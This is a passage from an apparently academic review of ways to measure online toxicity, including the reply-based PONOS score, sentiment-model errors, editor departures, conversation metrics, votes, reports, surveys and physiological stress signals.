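With model A, true shares of 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.52 and 0.31, so the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.7. With model B, it falls to 1.5. The ratio falls because a post with no negative replies no longer scores zero. The measured PONOS is therefore at best on an interval scale, and only if r and f are the same for every post.

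Scores made with different sentiment models are not comparable either. A post with 60% negative replies scores 0.15 with model B, while one with 30% scores 0.31 with model A. A reader who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the second post received a larger share of negative replies. Updating or replacing the sentiment model would also make new PONOS scores incomparable with earlier ones, as updates to Perspective did with toxicity scores.

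Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the polarised communities studied in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the language model that counted toxic posts missed 22 and wrongly flagged 25, so the overall rate was nearly right. But whether the errors cancel depends on how common the posts being counted are. Model A's errors cancel only when a third of the replies are negative. It overstates the share of negative replies in friendlier discussions and understates it in more hostile ones, which makes discussions look more alike than they are.

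The errors also depend on how people write. Of the 24 toxic posts that the model in *Anti-AI in the Wild* missed, ten used sarcasm or mild derision. That study counted toxic posts, not negative replies, but sarcasm is probably a problem for sentiment models too, because a reply like "Great job, genius" contains only positive words. If one community prefers sarcasm and another prefers plain abuse, a sentiment model may catch far fewer negative replies in the first and rank it as more welcoming.

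Researchers who know r and f can apply the same correction as for flag rates, which turns model A's 0.52 back into 0.6. As with flag rates, the correction works only for discussions like the labelled ones. Even for those, estimates of r and f from 273 labelled replies in one Reddit community would be rough.

### Checking the count by hand

PONOS still has one clear advantage over a toxicity score because it refers to something people can count. If a newspaper reports that Perspective gave a comment 0.85, neither the newspaper nor its readers can check whether that score is right, because no fact about the comment corresponds to it. If the newspaper reports that 24 of the 40 replies were negative, a reader can go through all 40 in a few minutes and object that five of the 24 were jokes. The corrected score is then 19 out of 40, or 0.48.

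Researchers can do the same with a sample. They can also recount old discussions with a better sentiment model if they kept the replies, and make two studies comparable by running one model on both sets. Readers can only make these checks if a study reports the number of replies behind each score, the PONOS variant, the sentiment model and its version, and the date the researchers collected the replies.

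## How well has the reply-based measure worked in tests?

Berezin and colleagues tested whether a program can predict a post's PONOS before anyone has replied, and whether existing toxicity classifiers already do so. On posts from r/BlackPeopleTwitter, their best model had an F1 of 0.69, about twice Perspective's. But the correct answers in this test were PONOS scores, so the test measures how well each program predicts negative replies, which may not be the same as detecting toxicity.

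### Labelling the replies

To choose a sentiment model, the researchers had people label 273 replies to 56 messages from the subreddit. If a message had many replies, they kept only the seven with the highest Reddit scores.

The researchers recruited 11 raters, seven men and four women aged 21 to 60, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Since the raters weren't recruited from the subreddit, some may have missed its running jokes. The researchers kept the labels of only four raters, based on attention checks and the consistency of their labels. The kappa of 0.48 measures agreement among these four, and it may well have been lower among all 11.

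Berezin and colleagues chose Qwen 3, which had an F1 of 0.78 for negative replies, but the small sample makes this figure uncertain. If 100 of the 273 replies were negative, for example, the 95% interval around its 80% recall would run from 71% to 87%. The sample also favoured popular replies, while PONOS counts unpopular ones too.

The sentiment model was prompted to count disagreement as negative, which can change a score greatly. Suppose a post praising a singer gets 40 replies, of which four condemn the post and 20 politely disagree with it. Its PONOS is 0.6 if disagreement counts as negative, but 0.1 if only condemnation does. Berezin and colleagues define toxicity as causing stress by breaking a group's norms, and 20 polite disagreements are weak evidence of that.

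### Predicting replies that don't exist yet

A direct predictor takes a post and estimates its PONOS. It works much like a toxicity classifier, but it predicts the share of negative replies instead of human raters' judgments.

The alternative is to have a language model write replies that the community might give. The sentiment model labels these replies, and the share labeled negative is the predicted PONOS. If the language model writes ten replies to "Only an idiot would trust this mayor" and seven are labeled negative, the prediction is 0.7. A moderator can read the replies to see whether the imagined commenters object to the insult or defend the mayor, but real commenters may object to something else.

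Generated replies also vary by chance. Even if a model perfectly imitated a community in which 30% of replies to a post were negative, five or more of its ten replies would be negative about 15% of the time. Generating more replies reduces this variation but takes more computation.

### The results

To calculate F1, the researchers had to divide the posts into toxic and non-toxic ones according to their PONOS.

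| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Generated replies, model adapted to the community | 0.69 |
| Best direct predictor | 0.59 |
| Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI | 0.33–0.35 |
| Generated replies, model not adapted | 0.27 |

Generating replies was the best method when the language model was adapted to the community. Without that adaptation it was the worst, performing below the toxicity classifiers, so asking a general-purpose language model to imagine an audience is not enough.

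The best direct predictor generated no replies, yet it closed about 0.25 of the 0.35 gap between the classifiers and the adapted model. Most of the adapted model's lead over Perspective therefore seems to come from targeting PONOS, since Perspective was built to predict something else.

Berezin and colleagues do not report how many posts were in the test, what share of them counted as toxic, or any margins of error. The F1 scores are hard to interpret without that share. A program that flags every post has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of toxic posts, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). That is 0.33 if 20% of the posts are toxic, about the same as Perspective's score, and 0.69 if 53% are. The order of the methods doesn't depend on the share, but we need it to tell whether the toxicity classifiers were any better than flagging everything.

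### Nearly equal errors

The adapted model and the best direct predictor were much closer on mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual PONOS. It was 0.042 for one and 0.043 for the other. Both figures correspond to a typical error of about 0.2, such as predicting 0.5 for a post whose actual PONOS is 0.3.

Two predictors can have the same squared error but very different F1 scores. In this invented example, a post counts as toxic if its PONOS is at least 0.5.

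| Post | Actual PONOS | Cautious predictor | Bold predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Both predictors are off by 0.15 on every score. The bold one flags the two toxic posts and gets a perfect F1 of 1, while the cautious one flags nothing and gets 0. If the cautious predictor's threshold were 0.4 instead of 0.5, its F1 would also be 1.

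Something similar may explain the gap between 0.69 and 0.59, since models trained to minimise squared error tend to keep their predictions close to the average. If so, lowering the direct predictor's threshold might remove much of the gap. A researcher who only wants to estimate PONOS, without sorting posts into two groups, has little reason to generate replies.

An error of 0.042 is also hard to judge. If the standard deviation of the posts' PONOS scores were 0.2, predicting the average score every time would give an error of 0.04. But some error is unavoidable because the actual scores vary by chance. If every post had five independent replies, each with a 30% chance of being negative, even a program that predicted 0.3 for every post would have an error of 0.042.

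### Negative replies as the correct answer

A classifier can detect insults perfectly and still do badly on this test. Suppose 20 of 100 posts get mostly negative replies. Six of these insult someone, and the other 14 only express unpopular opinions. Ten more posts contain insults that the community finds funny, so they get friendly replies.

A classifier that flags all 16 insulting posts and nothing else detects insults without error. But only six of those posts got mostly negative replies, so its precision on the reply-based measure is 0.375. In total, 20 posts got mostly negative replies, so its recall is 0.3. Its F1 is 0.33, equal to the lowest of the three classifiers' scores.

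The low scores therefore don't show that Perspective, Detoxify or OpenAI misjudged toxicity. To test that, researchers would have to ask members of the community which posts were toxic, then compare the answers with the scores from PONOS and the classifiers. The existing human labels describe the sentiment of replies, so they can't replace this test.

Errors in the sentiment model can also give an advantage to methods that predict PONOS. If Qwen 3 misclassifies friendly slang as condemnation in both the real and the generated replies, the predicted PONOS may match the actual one because both contain the same error. Perspective would then look wrong for giving the post a low score. Using human labels for the real replies in the final test would remove this advantage.

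### The largest disagreements

Berezin and colleagues also examined the posts on which the classifiers and PONOS disagreed most. The classifiers flagged harmless posts in African American English and missed a politely worded but provocative opinion that drew negative replies.

The dialect cases are good evidence of classifier errors, because we can recognise a friendly phrase as friendly without counting replies. The provocative opinion is harder to judge. It may have insulted part of the community without using a rude word, and a good toxicity measure should detect that kind of insult. Or people may have only disagreed with it, and their disagreement counted as negative under the prompt. A high PONOS fits both explanations, so someone has to read the replies to tell which is right.

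Extreme cases also can't show how often each kind of error occurs. The largest disagreements tend to involve posts with unusual PONOS scores, and some of those scores are unusual only because the post had few replies or the sentiment model misclassified them.

### A comparison with human toxicity labels

*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) provides a test in which people labelled the texts themselves. It studies fans of otome games, which are story-based romance games aimed mainly at women, and its labels keep disagreement separate from toxicity. The F1 scores were:

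| Detector | Reddit | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Detector using DeepSeek-V3 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Perspective's score on Reddit is close to its score in the PONOS experiment, even though the correct answers in the Reddit test came from people judging toxicity. Classifiers can therefore do badly in a particular community for reasons unrelated to PONOS. However, the similar scores don't mean that Perspective did equally badly in both tests. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that only about 4% of the Reddit texts were toxic, so flagging everything would have given an F1 of 0.08.

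The detector using the language model DeepSeek-V3 did much better than Perspective without using a post's replies to measure toxicity. Berezin and colleagues compared their predictors with ready-made classifiers, so their results don't show whether PONOS would improve on a detector like the DeepSeek-V3 one. A language-model rater given a description of the community's norms would be a stronger baseline.

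### Can language models imitate a community?

Nobody seems to have repeated the PONOS experiment in a second community. Other researchers have tested the ability it depends on, which is predicting how a group will react to a particular text.

The broadest test is *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026), which collected 9,947 comments from 207 Reddit communities on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19. It used posts from 2020 with at least ten comments, and treated up to five of the most upvoted direct replies as the community's reaction. Two Gemini models wrote one simulated comment for each post. GPT-5 labelled the tone of the real and simulated comments, and the researchers used these labels to classify each reaction as positive, negative or neutral/mixed.

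Each model wrote its comments under three conditions: with only the article, with the article and the community's name, or with the article, the name, the community's description of itself and instructions to reason step by step. Adding the name made Gemini 3.1 Pro considerably better at reproducing which communities were generally more positive or negative. It helped much less with individual posts, where the share of simulated comments with the right attitude rose from 59% to 63%. For the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share fell from 63% to 62%. Results also improved for some communities but worsened for others.

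A model can estimate a forum's average PONOS from how hostile the forum usually is, without being able to predict which posts will cause trouble. A moderator who wants to screen posts before publication needs predictions for individual posts, and the Gemini models were weak at these. When a community did not react negatively to a post, the simulated comments were on average more negative than the real ones, so a PONOS predicted from the simulated comments would tend to be too high.

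These results fit the F1 of 0.27 that Berezin and colleagues got without adaptation. They don't contradict the 0.69, because Wen and colleagues gave the models names and descriptions but did not train them on the communities' replies. The models also wrote only one comment per post, which made the test harder because a single comment can't represent a divided audience.

### What adaptation changes

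In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on real replies helps three small language models predict how particular people would reply to a post or article. For each language, they trained the models on replies from 3,800 people and tested them on 650 others. They measured how far each generated reply was in meaning from the real one, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better.

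In English, training reduced the distance for Llama 3.1 from 0.420 to 0.397. In German, the wording became closer to that of the real replies, but the distance barely changed. In Luxembourgish, the replies came closer to the right length, but the distance rose from 0.579 to 0.605. So a model can learn a community's style without learning what its members think. This is a risk for PONOS predictions in any language or dialect the model knows poorly, although the adapted model's result on r/BlackPeopleTwitter suggests it had learned more than style.

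Even a small difference in what a reply expresses can change PONOS. In one of the paper's examples, somebody complains about a meeting that could have been an email. The real reply sympathises, but the trained model's reply says the person should be grateful to have a job. A sentiment model would probably count only the second as negative. Conversely, two replies that share hardly any words count the same in PONOS if both are negative. Comparing replies by wording or overall meaning therefore only indirectly tests whether a model can predict PONOS.

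Schwager and colleagues also found that examples of a person's earlier replies worked better than a written biography. Once they had trained the models, adding a biography to those examples no longer helped. This suggests predicting PONOS by giving the model real replies from the community instead of a description of its members.

Researchers could also simulate an audience one person at a time. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) prompts a language model with a persona, profile details such as follower count, an article and the discussion so far, and has it write that person's next comment. Repeating this for many personas would give a set of replies to count.

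But the prompt assumes that the person will comment, and most readers never do. If readers who disapprove are more likely to reply, an accurate simulation in which every reader comments would predict the real replies poorly but give a better estimate of how many readers disapprove.

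## What other reactions can be measured?

PONOS counts only the people who answer a post. Others leave the discussion, downvote the post, report it, or say nothing and feel worse. Leaving is the most relevant of these reactions to the usual definition of toxicity, which describes a toxic comment as likely to make people leave.

### Editors who leave Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes a record of every edit, so anyone can see when a volunteer stops contributing. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, combined this record with 57 million comments left on editors' personal talk pages in six languages. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored at least 0.8 on any of six Perspective attributes.

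For each editor who received such a comment, they counted the days with at least one edit in the 100 days before it and the 100 days after. They did the same for similarly active editors who had received a harmless comment, and compared the two changes:

change linked to toxicity = (after − before, toxic comment) − (after − before, harmless comment).

If the first group went from 20 active days to 17, and the second from 20 to 18.2, the difference would be −1.2 days, which is the actual result for the English edition. In the other editions, the loss ranged from 0.3 days in Italian to 1.9 in French. Smirnov and colleagues warn against comparing languages, however, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same in each.

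Newcomers were the most vulnerable. After a toxic comment on their first or second edit, they were 1.8 times less likely to continue. But 47% of English Wikipedia editors leave after a single edit anyway. If a toxic comment divides the 53% who would normally stay by 1.8, about 29% stay and 71% leave, and two thirds of those who leave would have left without the comment. One person's departure is therefore weak evidence about the comment before it, though the loss of editors may be serious for Wikipedia.

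Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that a wider quarrel may have caused both the toxic comment and the loss of interest, which would make the effect of toxicity look larger than it was. Perspective's errors probably made the effect look smaller, as misclassified comments usually did in the researchers' simulations.

### Readers who stay

An experiment can rule out the wider quarrel as an explanation, because it randomly assigns who sees the toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them, without notifying them. It hid anything that scored above 0.3, usually on Detoxify. This was 7% of the posts, comments and replies on their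 screens.

These users were slightly less active on the three sites during the six weeks without toxicity, the opposite of what we would expect if toxicity drives people away. An index of time spent, posts, clicks and similar activity fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. The users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

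The other half of the users saw everything, so some of the drop may have come from having less to read. A survey experiment with 4,120 people in the same paper makes it less likely that this explains the whole drop. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so.

People can open the comments on a post without enjoying it. The survey also asked how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. There was suggestive evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one. Swearing hardly changed the amount. Clicks alone would not have shown this difference.

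These results are compatible with the losses on Wikipedia, because people targeted by toxic comments may leave while bystanders stay to watch. A toxic comment on an editor's own talk page is usually aimed at that editor, whereas most toxic posts in a social media feed attack someone other than the reader.

### Conversations that keep growing

Researchers without access to an experiment often look at the size of conversations instead. For *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) collected 1.18 million conversations around American news outlets and election candidates. Larger conversations and those with longer reply chains had a higher share of toxic tweets.

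This doesn't mean that the toxicity made them grow, because a tweet that reaches more people also reaches more strangers, and strangers' replies were more often toxic. In the news conversations, 30% of replies to a toxic tweet were toxic when neither person followed the other, compared with 22–24% when at least one did.

The definition of a toxic conversation can also create a link between toxicity and size. Salehabadi, Groggel and colleagues (2021), in *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets*, called a conversation toxic if it contained at least one toxic tweet, and found that toxic conversations were longer. But longer conversations have more chances to contain a toxic tweet. If 3% of tweets were toxic at random, 6% of conversations with two tweets would count as toxic, and 46% of those with 20. They also found that toxic conversations had fewer participants, as we would expect if a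 few people argued at length while others kept out. This finding is more informative, because the definition would tend to produce the opposite result.

Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, tried to measure participation directly in about 500 million comments from eight platforms. They cut long threads into equal slices and divided the number of different commenters in each slice by the number of comments. This ratio fell as threads went on, in much the same way in toxic and non-toxic threads, while the share of toxic comments stayed about level. They conclude that toxicity doesn't, on average, discourage people from taking part.

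However, the ratio can miss people who leave. Suppose ten people write 20 comments in one slice, and five of them leave because of an insult. If five newcomers replace them and the ten again write 20 comments, the ratio is 0.5 both times. Avalle and colleagues also point out that they can't observe silent readers, who may not have joined because of toxicity.

An experiment by Alison Young Reusser and others asked people how free they would feel to contribute, but it doesn't fill this gap. It is a registered report, which means that reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect the data. Young Reusser's answers to the reviewers show that the plan was to compare replies to toxic comments. Participants read toxic Reddit comments, each followed by a reply that kindly corrected the commenter, kindly went along with the comment, or retaliated. No group read a harmless comment instead,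 so the experiment can't show what toxicity itself does. It also recorded how people said they felt, not whether they left. Chambers (2023), in *Benevolent correction may provide a promising antidote to online toxicity*, recommended the finished study.

### Why departure is a poor yardstick

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same toxic text can repel some readers and engage others, depending on their relationship to it. If so, we can't measure how toxic a text is by counting the people who leave, even with perfect data. For example, a post that drives out its ten targets and attracts 50 spectators would show a net gain of 40 people.

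The evidence is also partly circular. The Wikipedia, Twitter and browser studies all used Perspective or Detoxify to decide which texts were toxic, so they tested whether people leave after comments that these classifiers flag. A polite remark that made people leave would have counted as non-toxic.

Whether people leave is still worth measuring for its own sake. A forum that wants to keep its newcomers can count how many post again and test whether a new rule or a friendlier welcome changes that number, without using a toxicity score. Outsiders can make the same count wherever the posting history is public, but only the platform can measure how long people spent reading, unless volunteers install a browser extension that records it.

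### What happens later in the conversation

Several measures score the discussion that follows a post. Anyone can calculate them by downloading whole threads, as long as the platform still allows it. They don't measure the reactions of people who read without commenting.

The simplest is the average toxicity of the comments a post receives. Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, call a post "toxicity resilient" if this average is low. They scored 1.4 million Reddit posts, with five to ten direct comments each, using OpenAI's moderation model. At a threshold of 0.5, the posts divided as follows:

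| | At least one toxic comment | No toxic comment |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic post | 6% | 2% |
| Non-toxic post | 47% | 45% |

Three quarters of the toxic posts drew a toxic comment, but so did half of the non-toxic posts. Most posts that drew toxic comments were not toxic themselves. A post's own toxicity score correlated only weakly with the average toxicity of its comments (rank correlation 0.26). A model trained to predict that average from the post's text reached 0.70, so the text contained information about the comments' toxicity that the post's score left out.

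A post can easily meet the "at least one toxic comment" threshold by chance. About 12% of the comments were toxic, so if toxic comments had been spread across posts at random, roughly two thirds of posts with nine comments would have received one. Seckin and colleagues use the average for the rest of their analysis, which avoids this problem. But they had to leave out deleted comments, so quick moderation makes posts look more resilient, just as it lowers PONOS.

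An average also ignores how many people join in. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2024), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, wanted to know which replies to hate speech calm a discussion and which inflame it. Their score for the conversation after a reply is

S = 0.8 × (sum of √u over all users) − 0.2 × (sum of √c over all users),

where u is the number of uncivil comments a user writes and c the number of civil ones. The square root makes each further comment by the same person count for less, so an argument that draws in many people scores higher than one person's rant.

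| Comments after the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Five uncivil, all by one person | 1.8 |
| Five uncivil, by five people | 4.0 |
| One uncivil and four civil, by five people | 0 |
| None | 0 |

Two assistants compared 240 pairs of conversations and agreed on which was more uncivil in 194 of them. On those pairs, the score matched their judgment 94% of the time, compared with 89% for the simple share of uncivil comments. The improvement is modest and was measured only on the easier cases, since the test left out the pairs on which the assistants disagreed.

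As the last two rows of the table show, a reply so unpleasant that everyone stops talking gets the same score as one that starts a mostly friendly exchange. Silence is common here, because the average reply to a hateful comment was followed by only 2.4 comments. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are also a choice, and Yu and colleagues suggest that each platform could set its own. But scores with different weights would not be comparable.

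### Measuring a storm

Ten insults in five minutes may be harder to bear than ten in a month. Akter, Singh and Atrey, in *Forecasting “Neg Storms”*, therefore use the times of comments to calculate a "Comment Storm Severity". They take the rate of toxic comments among the first ten comments as a baseline, then look for later periods with a higher rate. The severity is the largest value, over all later periods, of

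(toxic comments per hour in the period − baseline) × (24 hours / length of the period)<sup>0.6</sup>.

If no period exceeds the baseline, the severity is zero. The second factor gives short bursts more weight. The described procedure uses periods of between five minutes and 24 hours.

With these settings, the five-minute period always gives the highest value. If we cut any longer period into five-minute pieces, at least one piece must have a rate at least as high as the whole period's, and the formula gives shorter periods more weight. The severity therefore depends only on the baseline and the largest number of toxic comments within five minutes.

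Suppose the baseline is 0.2 toxic comments an hour. One toxic comment in five minutes is a rate of 12 an hour, so an isolated toxic comment has a severity of (12 − 0.2) × 29.9, or about 353. A thread with 12 toxic comments spread evenly over a day also gets 353, because no two fall within the same five minutes. Two toxic comments within five minutes would roughly double the severity.

The measure can also miss discussions that were toxic from the start, because it compares later comments with a baseline and so picks out discussions that get worse. If the first ten comments are all toxic and arrive within ten minutes, the baseline is 60 toxic comments an hour. If four toxic comments then arrive every five minutes, the rate is only 48 an hour, so the thread gets a severity of zero.

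Akter and colleagues also tried to forecast the severity from the first ten comments, using 1,969 threads from Instagram and 199 from Reddit. Their best model explained about 24% of the variation. The timing of the early comments predicted severity better than their content did. This could help moderators decide which threads to watch.

### Does toxicity breed toxicity?

A measure can also exaggerate how much toxicity a comment provokes if it includes the comment's own toxicity score. In *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations*, Shankaran and Sharma (2024) calculate the "toxic accumulation" of a Reddit comment by adding its own toxicity score to the accumulation of each direct reply, then dividing by the number of replies plus one. Across more than 900,000 comments, they found a correlation of 0.64 between a comment's toxicity and its accumulation, and concluded that toxic comments lead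 to toxic conversations.

But a comment's accumulation includes its own score, so the two would be correlated even if replies had nothing to do with the comment. If a comment has one reply that nobody answers, and the comment's and reply's scores are independent and vary equally, the correlation is 0.71. With two such replies it is 0.58. A correlation of 0.64 is therefore no evidence of contagion.

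Better evidence comes from studies that separate the two. In the news conversations that Saveski and colleagues collected, 30% of replies to toxic tweets were toxic, compared with 18% of replies to other tweets. The browser experiment adds evidence of cause and effect. When the extension hid toxic posts from people, the average toxicity of what they wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

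### The classifier comes back in

All four of these conversation measures use a classifier to decide which comments are toxic or uncivil, so their results depend on that classifier's scale. Seckin and colleagues average scores from OpenAI's model. Yu and colleagues call a comment uncivil if any of three classifiers flags it. If each of the three wrongly flagged 5% of civil comments, together they would wrongly flag between 5% and 15%, depending on how much their errors overlapped. Akter and colleagues use a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa, with a threshold of 0.5, and Shankaran and Sharma use one trained on ToxiGen.

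The choice of classifier can reverse the result for a particular thread. Shankaran and Sharma cite an obscene pun on a singer's name that their classifier scored 0.98 and Perspective scored 0.02. A comment that drew a string of such puns would have a high accumulation with their classifier and a low one with Perspective.

Averages are no more reliable. On the American political tweets discussed earlier, Perspective gave higher scores on average than OpenAI's endpoint. A post with replies like these would look more resilient to a researcher who used OpenAI's endpoint than to one who used Perspective. Seckin and colleagues at least name a dated version of OpenAI's model, so other researchers can check whether they are using the same one.

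PONOS uses a sentiment model instead of a toxicity classifier, but that model's errors affect PONOS just as a classifier's errors affect toxicity scores. The remaining signals don't require a program to judge the text of replies.

### Votes and emoji

Voting takes less effort than replying, so more people do it. Most sites show the totals to anyone who can see the post, which makes votes easy to collect. But they rarely show how many people saw the post and did nothing, so ten likes from 20 readers look the same as ten likes from 10,000.

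A site that shows only the difference between upvotes and downvotes hides even more. A post with 100 of each scores zero, the same as a post nobody voted on. On a site with no downvote button, people who disapprove can only choose not to upvote.

Avalle and colleagues compared the average number of likes or upvotes on comments with Perspective's toxicity scores. Above a toxicity of 0.6, the average didn't rise with toxicity on any platform they examined. This suggests that the most toxic comments don't gain extra approval, but it doesn't show that people disliked them, because fewer people may have seen them.

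Emoji distinguish more reactions than a like button does, but they don't show who or what a reaction is aimed at. An angry face under a report about a flood is probably aimed at the flood or the officials who failed to prepare for it. A laughing face can mean that readers enjoyed a joke or that they are mocking the person who wrote it. A toxicity score based on the number of angry faces could therefore rank bad news above most insults.

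### User reports

A report is less ambiguous than a vote because it is a complaint about the post itself. Salehabadi and colleagues cite a study of the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers in which users' reports of toxic content were overwhelmingly correct, meaning they had high precision. Their recall is unknown, because nobody counts the toxic posts that readers see but don't report.

People are least likely to report a message when everyone who sees it agrees with it. Members of a private group that trades racist jokes may never report one. In a mixed group, people may report opinions they dislike, and organised groups can coordinate to report an opponent.

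The number of reports also depends on how many people see the post. A post with 50 reports and a million views has one report for every 20,000 views, while a post with five reports and 10,000 views has one for every 2,000, which is ten times the rate. Even rates are hard to compare between sites, because a site that shows its report button beside every post will probably receive more reports about the same posts than a site that hides it in a menu.

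The platform already has all this information. A community's moderators can usually see the reports made there, but outside researchers mostly have to rely on published totals.

### Asking people about their experiences

Researchers can use a survey to reach people who never reply, vote or report. They might ask, "In the past seven days, has anyone on this site insulted or threatened you?" If 12% of 1,000 randomly chosen users say yes, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Researchers can compare two sites if they ask the same question and choose people the same way on both, and the answers don't depend on a classifier.

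Surveys do depend on memory and on what people regard as an insult. They also leave out anyone who has quit, so they can miss a larger share of the victims when worse abuse drives more of them away. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 members are abused and 60 of those leave. A survey of the remaining 940 would find 40 victims, or about 4%, although 10% of the original members had been abused.

A 2015 survey cited by Smirnov and colleagues asked 3,845 Wikipedia editors about harassment. Of those who had witnessed it, 20% said they had stopped contributing for a while, and 5% said they had stopped altogether. Participation was voluntary, so people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer. But the survey gives the editors' own reasons for stopping, which their edit history can't.

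Surveys rarely identify the post that caused the trouble. A platform can link answers to a specific post by asking people about one they have just seen, although frequent questions would annoy them. Researchers can also ask people to name a price, as in the survey on hateful and profane posts. Prices are on a ratio scale, but they measure how much a person minds a post, and that may be more because it is boring than because it is offensive.

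### Distress

Questionnaires can also measure how people feel without mentioning toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used two standard questionnaires, the GAD-7 for anxiety and the PHQ-8 for depression. Their browser extension hid posts and comments with a Perspective score above 0.33 on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. They followed 664 people, including some who had nothing hidden and others who had a similar amount of content hidden at random.

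Hiding toxic content made people feel worse. A combined index of symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Loneliness rose more, by 0.34 standard deviations. Hiding content at random did not worsen symptoms, so the loss of content alone doesn't explain the effect. The researchers suggest that people can learn from even hostile posts what those around them are talking about. Consistent with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers.

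This is a single experiment with desktop users, and we can infer little from it about people who are the targets of abuse. But its result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use distress as a measure of toxicity, because a community's anxiety may fall when its discussions become kinder or when its members find more arguments to follow.

### Bodily signs of stress

If toxicity is the stress caused by a broken norm, as the theory behind PONOS holds, physical signs of stress might seem the best way to measure it. Skin conductance is the easiest of these to record. Two electrodes on the fingers pass a tiny current through the skin, which conducts better when a person sweats. The response begins within a few seconds, so researchers who show one post at a time can link it to a particular post.

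Skin conductance measures how strongly people react, but not whether the reaction is pleasant. A threat, an erotic picture and a winning goal can all raise it. Responses also weaken with repetition, so people may react less to the thirtieth insult than to the first. Researchers have to show each person the posts in a different order so that this doesn't distort the comparison.

Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to fall under stress. A common way to measure it is to square the differences between successive intervals, average the squares and take the square root. Intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds differ by 50, 60 and 50, so the variability is about 54 milliseconds. For intervals of 800, 805, 798 and 803 milliseconds, it is about 6.

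Real measurements usually need minutes of heartbeats, not just four beats. People often read a post in a few seconds, so the result describes a session on social media better than it describes any single post. Breathing, coffee and movement also affect the result.

Both signs could reveal stress in people who never reply and might not admit to it in a survey. But researchers need volunteers, equipment and time with each person, so they can test perhaps a few hundred posts, not millions. People may also read differently when they know someone is recording their pulse. Watches and fitness bands can record more people in daily life, but researchers would then need to know what each person was reading at every moment, which few people would want to share.

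### The signals side by side

| Signal | Whom it covers | Cost and access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving or lower activity | Anyone with a recorded history | Cheap where histories are public, otherwise mainly for platforms | People leave for many other reasons, and some stay to watch |
| Later conversation | People who comment | Cheap if threads can be downloaded | Inherits the scale of a toxicity classifier |
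| Votes and emoji | People who click | Cheap, with public totals on most sites | Unclear target and unknown audience |
| User reports | People who complain | Free for platforms, mostly closed to outsiders | Depends on audience size and on the report button |
| Surveys | Silent readers too, but not those who have quit | Moderate, open to anyone who can pay for a sample | Rarely traceable to a particular post |
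| Skin conductance and heart-rate variability | Volunteers only | High for each person | Shows arousal or stress, but not its cause |

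## When do hostile reactions fail to show toxicity?

People sometimes get angry at posts that wrong nobody and applaud posts that wrong someone. PONOS could therefore count hostile reactions perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether a post is toxic.

### Bad news and exposed falsehoods

Suppose a hospital announces that its maternity ward will close, and 30 of the 40 replies are furious. The announcement has a PONOS of 0.75, although it is polite and true. Berezin and colleagues accept that bad news and uncomfortable truths can cause stress without being toxic. One solution is to count only anger at the post itself, which their annotators recorded separately from anger at its subject. But people often blame whoever delivers bad news, and a reply such as "You should be ashamed of yourselves" could condemn the announcement, the closure or both.

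Reactions to a post can also become more hostile when the post itself hasn't changed. On X, users write corrections called community notes, which appear on a misleading post once enough other users find them helpful. Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2024), in *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, studied 2.2 million replies to 1,841 such posts and looked for a sudden change when the note appeared. Negativity rose by 7.3%, anger by 13.2%, and moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived wrong, by 16.0%. Berezin and colleagues counted a post as toxic if its PONOS was at least 0.5. If PONOS rose in the same proportion as negativity, a post at 0.48 would reach 0.52 and be counted as toxic.

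*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found a similar rise among replies that disputed a post's facts. Their average outrage score was 0.306 before the note and 0.364 after it, though the later replies came from fewer posts.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that people see spreading misinformation as a breach of social norms. If so, the extra anger is a response to a real offence, but one of dishonesty or carelessness rather than rudeness. A researcher who wants to measure insults could count only the replies posted before the note.

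### A majority against one speaker

A calm post in favour of stricter gun laws may get mostly angry replies on a forum for gun owners. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024) interviewed Reddit users who had posted about gun politics. Seven reported a good reception in communities that shared their political stance. In some other cases the reception was mixed or negative.

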